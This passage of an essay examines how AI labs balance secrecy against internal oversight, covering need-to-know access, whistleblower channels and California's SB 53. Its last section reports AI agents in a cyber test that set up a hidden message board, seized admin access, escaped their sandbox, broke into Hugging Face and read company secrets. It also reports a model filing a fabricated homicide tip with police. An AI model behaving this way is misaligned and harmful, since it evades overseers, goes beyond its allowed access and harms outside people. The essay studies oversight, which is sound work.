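The two kinds of information sometimes overlap. One of Buck's own examples is reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning, which was both a valuable commercial secret and very important for safety. OpenAI used it to build o1, a model it kept secret for about ten months. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, describes a practice called "information tenting". Staff working on o1, then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who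 had clearance for the project. Staff without clearance who might have had a good objection to how OpenAI was training its first reasoning model had no legitimate way to learn enough to raise it.

City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that tenting separated even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI* (2025), OpenAI sped up the changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that OpenAI suspected had learned from its own. The accounts rely on unnamed people close to the company. None of the accounts describes an unsafe practice that tenting concealed, so the claim that it could conceal one is an inference, though a reasonable one.

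### The number of readers

A simple model shows how the two risks change as more people gain access. Suppose each person has a 0.2% chance per year of leaking the work, on purpose or through a stolen password, and a 3% chance of noticing and reporting a given bad practice. Both figures are invented. If n people have access and act independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, and the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.97ⁿ.

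| People with access | Chance of a leak | Chance of a report | Chance of a report with shared silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 26% | 24% |
| 100 | 18% | 95% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 86% | nearly 100% | 60% |

Ten people are too few to catch most problems. A hundred would catch nearly everything, so expanding the group to a thousand mainly increases the risk of a leak. Adding an eleventh person raises the chance of a report by about 2.2 percentage points and the chance of a leak by only 0.2. Adding a 101st raises the chance of a report by 0.14 points, slightly less than the 0.16-point increase in the chance of a leak.

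The best number depends on what is at stake. Let B be the value of catching the bad practice and L the cost of a leak. The net value of giving n people access is then

B(1 − 0.97ⁿ) − L(1 − 0.998ⁿ)

and it is highest at about n = ln(15.2 × B/L) / 0.0285. If a leak costs as much as a catch is worth, the best number is about 96. If a leak costs ten times as much, it falls to about 15, and if a catch is worth ten times as much, it rises to roughly 175. B should also allow for the chance that there is no bad practice to find, which lowers it for a well-run project.

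If a leak would do more than about 15 times as much harm as a catch would do good, the formula gives a number below zero, and the lab should admit only the people the work requires. For most other projects, the exact number hardly matters. When B and L are equal, giving access to 50 or 200 people instead of 96 loses only a little over a tenth of the net value. But a lab that has drifted to 5 or 2,000 readers probably has a problem.

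The model's weakest assumption is that people act independently. They may all have signed the same strict confidentiality agreement, or watched the last person who complained lose a promotion. Or the practice may be so routine that nobody sees anything odd in it. Suppose that 40% of the time everyone stays silent for a shared reason like these, and that otherwise each person has a 5% chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance is still 3%. As the last column of the table shows, ten people catch almost as many bad practices as before, but a hundred catch only 60%, and going to a thousand adds almost nothing. With B and L equal, the best number of people drops to about 55.

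Those 55 people would catch about 56% of bad practices, with a 10% chance of a leak. Adding 945 colleagues who would stay silent in the same cases would raise the share caught to 60% and the chance of a leak to 86%. Adding just ten people who could still report in those cases, each with the usual 3% chance of doing so, would raise the share caught to 68% and the chance of a leak to 12%. So once a few dozen people can see a project, a lab gains far more from adding a few people who work under a different manager than from adding hundreds who work under the same one.

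If a lab ignores an employee's warning, the employee may eventually take it to a journalist, so ignoring staff is likely to lead to more leaks as well as fewer reports. This may be why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list whistleblower protection among their measures against insider threats, and put it as early as level 2.

### Where labs have drawn the line

Anthropic lets all full-time employees read its safety roadmap unredacted. It redacts the public version to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. Under its main safety policy, it must also brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly. At the illustrative leak rate, a document with a thousand readers would probably leak within a year. Anthropic must therefore expect its staff to leak less often than that rate implies, or have decided that it could tolerate a leak of the roadmap. The second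 view is reasonable, because a document about plans is worth much less to a rival than a training recipe.

Reading the roadmap does not let an engineer see other teams' training runs or test results. The rule also excludes contractors, who may see lapses that employees miss.

Anthropic has been experimenting with the opposite extreme, isolated networks. In May 2026, it doubted that working on them would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments, mainly to measure how much they would slow people down, and planned to run some of its models in them soon. Those measurements would be valuable if Anthropic published them, because RAND's experts were arguing about drawbacks that few people have measured.

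Anthropic's treatment of cryptographic research shows how quickly the right number of readers can change. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes two attacks in detail. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other works on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither threatened any system in use, so Anthropic had little reason to hide them.

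On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though neither saw an immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs and the US government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer, and that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the National Security Agency asked the two companies to pause the research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency.

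The case for a short access list is very strong here. Nobody can take back a stolen attack, so L in the model is enormous. B is small because a hundred extra readers would find little in the mathematics to object to on safety grounds.

Colleagues would not need to see any mathematics to check how the companies behaved once they had the findings. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the labs paused when the government asked. Staff could help answer that if they knew what their company had agreed to and could see, for example, whether the relevant computing jobs had stopped. The joint statement does not specify how many people have access or who can add to the list. The government at least knew about the work, which gives some outside check that most secret projects lack.

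Restricting who can read a finding also fails if other people can rediscover it. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so an employee with a strong internal model and some spare computing time might find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to their internal models, as well as their commercial ones, to stop them from helping to develop such attacks. AI tools can also expose restricted work more directly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to most of a company's code might show users material from projects they have no permission to see. Need-to-know rules now have to cover what a model may read and which questions it will answer, because staff could otherwise use the model to get around them.

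### Letting people check without letting secrets out

The easiest way to ease the conflict is to share summaries that leave out technical secrets, such as a system card for staff or a one-page account of which safety tests a project has run, failed and skipped. A lab could send the one-page account to hundreds of people at little risk.

The problem is that the team under scrutiny usually writes the summary. At level 5 in the Dr. Chen example, two researchers from the recipe team write it and a security officer checks that it doesn't reveal too much, but nobody checks whether it reveals too little. A lab could assign the second check to a safety reviewer who has read the full material and who signs the summary only if it mentions everything a worried colleague would want to know.

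Monitoring sensitive work requires reviewers with clearance for each project. They would add little risk of a leak, and because looking for problems is their job, they should be much better at it than ordinary colleagues. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of catching a given bad practice, five reviewers have a 67% chance of catching it, with a 1% chance of a leak. It would take 37 ordinary colleagues to do as well, with a 7% chance of a leak. The comparison assumes that the five reviewers judge independently, which is unlikely if they share an office and a boss.

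The strictest level of RAND's scheme also restricts cleared reviewers, because it bars staff in the most sensitive compartments from working in any other. Giving each project its own reviewer would comply with this rule, but those reviewers would miss problems spread across projects, such as the poisoned dataset that left traces in three teams' systems. One solution is to let someone see only who ran what, when, and with what test result, for every project. RAND's level 5 already includes roughly similar staff, who handle requests between compartments and are cleared to see descriptions of the material but not its technical content. They would also need instructions to look for safety problems.

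Reviewers who stay with one team for years may start to share its blind spots. At level 4, RAND recommends compulsory holidays and rotating duties, because irregularities are often discovered when the usual person is away. Security teams want these measures to catch thieves, but they would also bring in someone who does not yet see the team's shortcuts as normal.

Read-only access lets people look at work without being able to change it. This is a strong defence against sabotage and is enough for many kinds of oversight. The engineer who spotted the edited safety test only needed to read the change log. But read-only access does little to prevent the theft of ideas, since anyone who has read a training recipe knows it. Labs should therefore give many people read-only access to change logs and test results, and far fewer people access to recipes. They can protect weights even better by letting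 reviewers question a model without being able to read the file.

A lab can also allow fairly wide access and log every use of it. RAND's stricter levels add a hidden mark to each recipient's copy of a document, so the company can trace a leaked copy to the person who received it. Logging deters deliberate thieves and helps investigators, but it does little to stop someone from mentioning a secret in conversation.

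Logs can also deter employees from looking into safety concerns. In RAND's level 3 example, a pattern of requests for material from several compartments is a warning sign. A spy would produce that pattern, but so would a conscientious employee checking whether small oddities in different teams point to a serious problem. That employee may stop making requests if they expect security to question them. A lab could let staff register a safety question with a cleared reviewer before they start looking, and have the reviewer gather the material for them. Security would then know that the requests had a legitimate purpose, and the employee's manager would not need to know who had asked.

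## How does a concern reach someone who can act on it?

Suppose the engineer's team lead has dismissed the edited safety test as flaky and considers the matter closed. The engineer still thinks the model is unsafe to release, so she needs another way to reach someone who must respond.

Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people with concerns about the AI companies they work for. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 podcast interview, Koch says people can report a concern inside the company, take it to a regulator or go public. Most people start by reporting it inside the company. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page for its campaign on reporting policies, cites 2021 figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays for tips about financial misconduct. Three-quarters of the people it paid had first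 tried to get the problem fixed within their own organisation.

### Knowing that the channel exists

AIWI ran an anonymous survey of staff at frontier labs. In the early results that Koch described, 55% of respondents did not know about the reporting policy their company claims to have. The vast majority had received no training on it. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none had much confidence that a government would understand their report or act on it.

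Koch gave these results as percentages, and their reliability depends on how many people answered. With 20 respondents, a result of 55% would be consistent with a true share of about 34% to 74%. With 200, the range would be 48% to 62%. AIWI recruited partly through its own network, so the survey may over-represent staff who already worry about safety. But those staff are the most likely to have looked up the policy, so ignorance of it could be even more common among their colleagues.

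Staff may know about a reporting channel and still not trust it. One respondent expected a formal report to bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal, and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone took the training on internal reporting. Any lab where this happens could easily fix it by making the training compulsory, because managers could then infer nothing from attendance.

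About half of the respondents also doubted their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk. AIWI's Third Opinion service, which opened in late 2024, lets staff anonymously ask independent experts a question without disclosing confidential information or naming their employer. The engineer could ask, for example, whether skipping the hard cases in a test of that kind would make the result meaningless.

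AIWI and Coventry University have since opened a new survey to employees of six companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and Meta. They screen respondents with trivial questions about the industry that only an insider could answer, because asking for a work email address would put off the people AIWI most needs to hear from.

### One report's path through OpenAI

OpenAI revised its Raising Concerns Policy in January 2026, and the published version describes most of the path a report takes. The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Contractors should raise a concern with their own employer first unless it is an emergency or involves OpenAI employees.

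OpenAI reasonably prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first, because judging them takes a lot of context. The engineer has already tried that. She can now go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. The line accepts anonymous reports at any hour.

OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify someone who reports anonymously through the line. Compliance can still send her questions, and she can answer without giving her name. These protections help, but what she writes may still identify her. If she mentions the night the agent edited the test, anyone who can search the company's logs could check who opened that part of the change log, and might find only four people. Need-to-know access shrinks the group of suspects, and a central activity record would make them easier to find. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower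 Protections in SB 53* notes that California law does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify an internal whistleblower. A lab could ban such searches itself and have someone outside management check the record of who searched for what.

Compliance then classifies the report. OpenAI treats a breach of law or company policy as misconduct, and a good-faith worry that a model could cause harm as an AI safety concern. Only misconduct gets a formal investigation. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the report, interviews the people involved, and normally updates the reporter within 30 days. For some kinds of complaint, including retaliation, it may check on the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

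When someone raises a safety concern at OpenAI, Compliance and relevant experts check whether the right people made, or are making, the decision with enough information. If not, they can take the matter to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The person who raised the concern hears when the review has ended, but OpenAI sets no deadline for that.

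This process should work well for the engineer if the head of safety approved the model after hearing only about a flaky test. Compliance would find that the decision rested on bad information and send it back. The process would help much less if the head of safety knew everything and approved the launch anyway, because the right person would have made an informed decision, even if it was a bad one. In that case, the engineer's best option may be to report misconduct as well, if she has reason to think somebody intentionally broke a safety policy. OpenAI lists such intentional violations as misconduct, but it also lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, as a safety concern, so a report could plausibly take either route.

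The process can also be too slow. The engineer found the edit about nine days before the launch, but even the faster route allows 30 days for an update, so the company could release the model well before she heard anything. OpenAI commits to timely handling, and Compliance could call her sooner. But a lab that wants its channel to prevent harm as well as investigate it should have a separate path for reports about an imminent launch, with an answer due before the launch date.

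OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, including isolating someone or singling them out. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is fair in principle, but a resentful manager would describe a retaliatory review the same way. Staff also may not be able to enforce the promise against retaliation in court. AIWI explains in its assessment of the policy that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly say they do and employment contracts do not disclaim it. US technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

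### Anthropic's channel for policy breaches

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under internal policies that were not public at the time. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, though it also seems to cover research partners and evaluation organisations. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes how it works.

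Staff report concerns through NAVEX, an outside platform that lets them stay anonymous. Current and former Anthropic staff can use it from a personal device, and they receive a password for logging back in to exchange messages. By default, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Reports about that officer's behaviour go to Anthropic's president.

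This arrangement gets a report to a very senior person who knows the policy well and can probably fix a problem quickly. But that officer also helps run the policy, so many reports of a breach will reflect on the officer's work without accusing the officer of anything. Sending a copy of every report to a director would reduce this conflict. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* similarly objected that OpenAI's earlier policy ran its channels through the legal team, whose job would include defending the company if the matter ended in court.

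Because the channel is limited to policy breaches, what it covers also depends on how Anthropic words its commitments. The engineer's report clearly qualifies if the policy requires the test that the agent edited, but probably does not if the test is only part of one of Anthropic's non-binding public goals.

Anthropic also promises to monitor how well staff comply with the policy, using internal and external reviews. According to AIWI, no other frontier lab had publicly committed to monitoring its reporting system. The commitment would be more valuable if Anthropic published the results.

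### Companies that keep their policies private

According to AIWI, as of December 2025 Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published no reporting policy or only fragments of one. All four acknowledge having a policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey that companies filled in themselves, xAI reported having a non-public policy, and the Chinese lab Z.ai declined to answer. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging who at Google DeepMind would receive the engineer's report, how the company would protect her identity or when she would get a reply. AIWI also cites an evaluation of reporting systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google, DeepMind's parent company, among the bottom three.

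AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025, and more than 35 people and organisations have signed it. AIWI demands that labs at least publish their policies, and also wants them to publish results, such as the number of reports, how many were anonymous, how satisfied reporters were and how many later left the company. No major AI company was publishing such figures when the campaign began.

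Labs have strong reasons to publish their policies. The policies contain procedures rather than trade secrets, job applicants can compare them before accepting an offer, and employees can read them at home without asking anyone for a copy. Publishing results takes more care, because if a lab says it received two reports this quarter and rejected one, colleagues may be able to guess who made the rejected report. Yearly totals, with small numbers given as ranges, would mostly solve this. A study cited by AIWI found that 54% of 70 Dutch companies publish statistics on their cases, so the problem is manageable.

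### What California requires

California's SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. A lab that finds a way to train an equally capable model with less computing power could stay below the threshold.

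The main provision is section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, reproduced on FindLaw. It bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees for protected reports, or using a contract or policy to prevent such reports. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include certain thefts of model weights and losses of control that cause injury. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

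Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable" internal process for anonymous reports. They must update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors. This requirement does not apply to an officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: safety concern | SB 53: large developers |
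|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | Aims for 2 business days | No set time | No set time |
| Later updates | Normally within 30 days | When the review ends | Every month |
| Who at board level hears | Audit Committee, in some serious cases | Safety and Security Committee, if Compliance escalates | Officers and directors, at least quarterly |

If the engineer is a covered employee and her report qualifies, OpenAI owes her monthly updates whichever heading it files the report under. The quarterly rule is an improvement because it leaves Compliance no discretion over whether directors hear about a report, but a report that arrives at a random point in the quarter waits about 45 days on average. The exception for an accused executive offers limited protection. If she accuses the chief executive, the other officers still receive her report, and most of them presumably answer to the chief executive.

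If OpenAI dismisses the engineer and she sues, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Putting this burden on the company helps her a great deal, because it holds most of the evidence about its own motives. The court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and when deciding whether to, it must consider the effect on colleagues who might otherwise be afraid to speak. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

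The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes. The Institute for Law & AI reasonably concludes that any deterrent would have to come from employees' willingness to sue. It also notes that employees need only good faith to use the internal channel, but need "reasonable cause" for their belief to be protected from retaliation. Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion may therefore have used the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identifies and punishes them.

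### What an employee can report

SB 53 protects covered employees who report either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules.

Protecting reports of danger was the bigger change, because California's general whistleblower law covers only breaches of law, and an AI lab can do something very dangerous without breaking any. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter in June 2024.

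But Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Institute for Law & AI reads this definition as excluding cyberattacks directed by a person. That exclusion is a serious gap for internal oversight, because a colleague might notice an employee using the lab's own model to break into other companies.

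Koch says that monitoring at one frontier lab was broken for three to four weeks after a major release. Any sensible employee would want that fixed, but it would be hard to report as a catastrophic risk, because they would need reasonable cause to believe that the gap created a specific danger of a single catastrophic incident.

A breach of the transparency rules may be much easier to show. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risks. If the framework promised the monitoring, its absence would be a breach. It would also be a breach if the engineer's lab told the public that the model passed a test it did not really take. The Institute for Law & AI considers these rules the law's major success, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports such a breach to the authorities, whether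 or not they count as a covered employee.

A lab's published promises determine much of what its staff can safely report. The more specific its framework is, the more commitments staff can cite when they raise a concern. This gives companies an incentive to promise less, though customers and regulators may press them to promise more.

### Leaving the company's channels

If the internal process fails, the engineer can go to the Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline. OpenAI tells staff they may contact outside authorities without notifying the company. It still forbids them to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, so she would be wise to talk to a lawyer before sending any files.

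An employee's name has some protection once a report goes outside the company. The law exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, according to CounselStack's text of it. From January 2027, the Attorney General must also publish a yearly summary with anonymised totals, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Those totals should be the first regular public figures on such reports, though they will omit concerns raised only inside a company. But the Institute for Law & AI found no requirement that the outside channel offer anonymity or confidentiality.

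It is also unclear what the Attorney General would do, because the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. No federal authority has established jurisdiction either. The survey respondents who doubted that government would act on a report had reason to, since an employee could get through every stage and reach an official who believes her but has no power to help.

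SB 53 protects employees who contact certain people, but outside safety evaluators are not on its list. It also does not explicitly protect employees who go to the press, even when danger is imminent. The omission of evaluators became more important in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, connects the dismissals to contact with evaluators, while OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information.

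### The European alternative

According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects a much wider group of people, including contractors, former employees, job applicants, suppliers, shareholders and people who help someone make a report. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the directive also covers family members, which would matter in the San Francisco area, where couples often both work in AI.

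The Directive also protects people who go public if they reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger. They may also go public without first reporting to the authorities if they reasonably expect retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This protection gives companies and regulators a strong reason to reply on time that California's law does not provide.

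The EU's rules cover a narrower range of subjects, because the report must concern a potential breach of EU law. Koch expected the Directive to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026. The Directive would then cover many safety failures, since the Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage systemic risks. In *Call on AI companies*, the post that launched its campaign, AIWI said it had good reason to believe that several labs' internal policies violated the Directive, but it did not name the labs.

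An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract would normally have to rely on Californian law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the United States has no general federal statute that protects private-sector whistleblowers, only laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railways and food safety. New York's existing law is broader than California's in that it covers contractors and protects reports of a significant danger to even one person.

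### Should the law protect more people?

The engineer may not be a covered employee, because she works on training and it is unclear whether that makes her "responsible for" addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The phrase could include everyone who works on information security, since the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, or it might mean only the few safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it probably includes most employees whose work relates to safety, but expects that a court may have to decide, so she might learn whether she is covered only after losing her job.

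The law's notice requirement gives an employee one clue about whether she is covered. A developer must notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by writing to each of them every year and getting an acknowledgement. If her company writes to individuals and she receives nothing, it presumably thinks she is not covered, but she can learn much less from a posted notice.

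The best argument for a narrow definition is that safety staff understand the risks, so their reports will be better informed. A law that invites everyone to report possible catastrophes could bury useful warnings under rumours and grievances. More people would also send sensitive material outside the company. The survey found that some insiders worry about false alarms too.

A rough calculation suggests that a lab can easily handle reports from employees outside its safety team. Suppose its 300 safety staff make 20 reports a year, five of which identify a real problem, and its 3,000 other employees make 90, six of which do. The other employees' reports are right much less often, but they identify more than half of the real problems. At ten hours per report, assessing theirs would take 900 hours a year, or about half of one person's time. These figures are invented, but the real ones would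 have to be very different to make the extra work a serious burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. OpenAI already invites safety concerns from all its personnel, including contractors, so it evidently considers the work manageable.

Limiting which staff are protected makes more sense for reports to the Attorney General, whose office has fewer experts and would be handling other companies' secrets. Even there, protecting more people from dismissal would not oblige the office to investigate every report, and the requirement of reasonable cause already denies protection to baseless ones. Even if a narrow rule leads to better-informed reports, safety staff can't report what they never see. The person who notices an odd file transfer or a disabled monitor may well work in infrastructure or customer support.

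Restricting who can use the internal channel also makes it less safe for those who still can. If only 30 people have access, an anonymous report must have come from one of them, and its details may narrow the search to two or three. Opening the channel to 3,000 people would make the safety staff who use it much harder to identify.

Contractors are the hardest group to justify leaving out. Labs hire them for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, where their job is to find dangerous behaviour, and some hold management roles. A full-time contractor on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee. The others would have to rely on the company's own promise not to retaliate, and a company can often get rid of a contractor by letting the contract expire.

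## What did internal monitoring and reporting catch and miss in 2026?

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's models sent the police a false tip about a murder. Both companies had logs of what their models were doing. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble weeks before the break-in and let the tests continue. Anthropic noticed nothing for more than two months, then stopped running all tests of that type.

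### Eight weeks at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI, which published an account of the incident on August 26, ran the test in a sandbox meant to cut the agents off from the internet. Agents in the company's research environment could still download software through an internal service called Artifactory, and from May some of them used it to leave notes for one another. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between July 7 and 13, and about 700 joined the attack.

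Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not name the team in its account, or explain what the team decided and whom it told. Testing continued, and six weeks later the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the board existed.

The team may have thought the notes were odd but harmless. In the first one, from May 12, an agent asked for a missing file. Disallowed internet access is harder to dismiss, because the company had set up the controls to prevent it. But the team may have had no rule about whom to tell. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incident, so researchers could have assumed the security team was responsible for it when that team did not know about it.

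On June 27, a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The decision is understandable because ExploitGym asks agents to hack things, so an alert about hacking during ExploitGym has an obvious innocent explanation. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. On June 29, agents ran their own code inside the service for the first time, which stopping the run might have prevented. The leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board more than a week after their own staff had identified it.

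Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. An alert followed on July 5, and this time the responders opened a security incident. They discovered the administrator-level takeover, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on July 6 and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7.

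The repair was quick and competent, but it fixed only the software, and the same models went back to the same test. One of them, an internal research model, had trained while agents had the message board and accidental internet access, so it may have learned to look for both. Agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack itself, which ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about whether the intruder had affected its data.

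OpenAI found out because its agents had also started attacking OpenAI's own systems. An alert about this arrived at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, whose own investigation had already found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21.

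If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned of the attack from the victim. OpenAI also didn't fully know which of its models were running during the clean-up. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version still running. With a central activity record, staff should be able to check within minutes which models are running.

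### Pressure to keep testing

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees told top executives they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The New York Times, whose reporters saw the emails, reported the warnings in an article carried by Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

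Their warning got through the first three of the four steps. The employees saw a problem and reported it to people with the authority to fix it, but nothing changed. A better reporting channel would have done little to help, because their warning had already reached the company's top leaders.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, includes a reply from an OpenAI spokesman, who said the company takes every safety report seriously, has dedicated channels for raising concerns, and has slowed some of its AI development. Employees said that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey make most day-to-day security decisions, with little involvement from chief executive Sam Altman.

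The emails are good evidence that executives put the schedule first at least once, but weaker evidence about what happened on June 27, because nothing published shows that the on-call staff knew of the exchange or felt the same pressure. But I would be surprised if they didn't.

 Staff usually know what their executives want without reading the emails.

Independent security researchers told the Times of a similar experience. They said they had found bugs that exposed OpenAI employees' internal messages, and that the company initially disregarded their reports. The spokesman said that OpenAI acts on such reports immediately.

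### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has expanded its AI monitors, which had focused on staff use of coding agents, to cover reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

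The pause rule is probably the most valuable change. It stops a test after an alert unless someone can show that the alert is false. The June 27 alert was real, but the default then was to continue the test unless someone found a reason to stop it. The rule would also have helped on July 19. Allowing thirty minutes for the notification and thirty for the decision, it would have paused the runs at about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the secrets.

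OpenAI is still working on other changes. It is developing severity levels that determine which behaviours staff must escalate. These behaviours include unauthorised coordination between agents, which would have covered the sighting in late May. It plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who may pause work, notify outsiders or approve a restart. It is also building tools to halt a given type of evaluation across the company, and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page.

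OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the next unfamiliar kind will probably be harder to catch. People also had much more notice than that in practice. The first intrusion, on July 11, came 46 days after the sighting in late May, 14 days after the June alert and six days after responders opened the security incident.

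The pause rule will also be hard to keep. If the monitors page staff 20 times a week, and in a quarter of cases nobody can rule out a real problem within half an hour, the rule would pause five experiments a week, most of them unnecessarily. Training teams would soon ask for a looser reading of "conclusively", and executives who want a model out on time could agree. OpenAI's plan clarifies who decides, but it doesn't protect responders whose decision delays a launch. Publishing how often staff pause experiments, and how often someone overrules them, would make any loosening visible.

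### The false murder tip

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic already sold to customers, was carrying out an automated test on the live internet. Anthropic described the task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model made up a sighting of someone "matching the description" and submitted it, although the page contained no description.

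Anthropic's instructions barred the model from buying things, signing up for or logging in to sites, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. A colleague who read the instructions beforehand might have asked what the model would do on a page with a contact form, and adding one line to the instructions would have fixed the gap.

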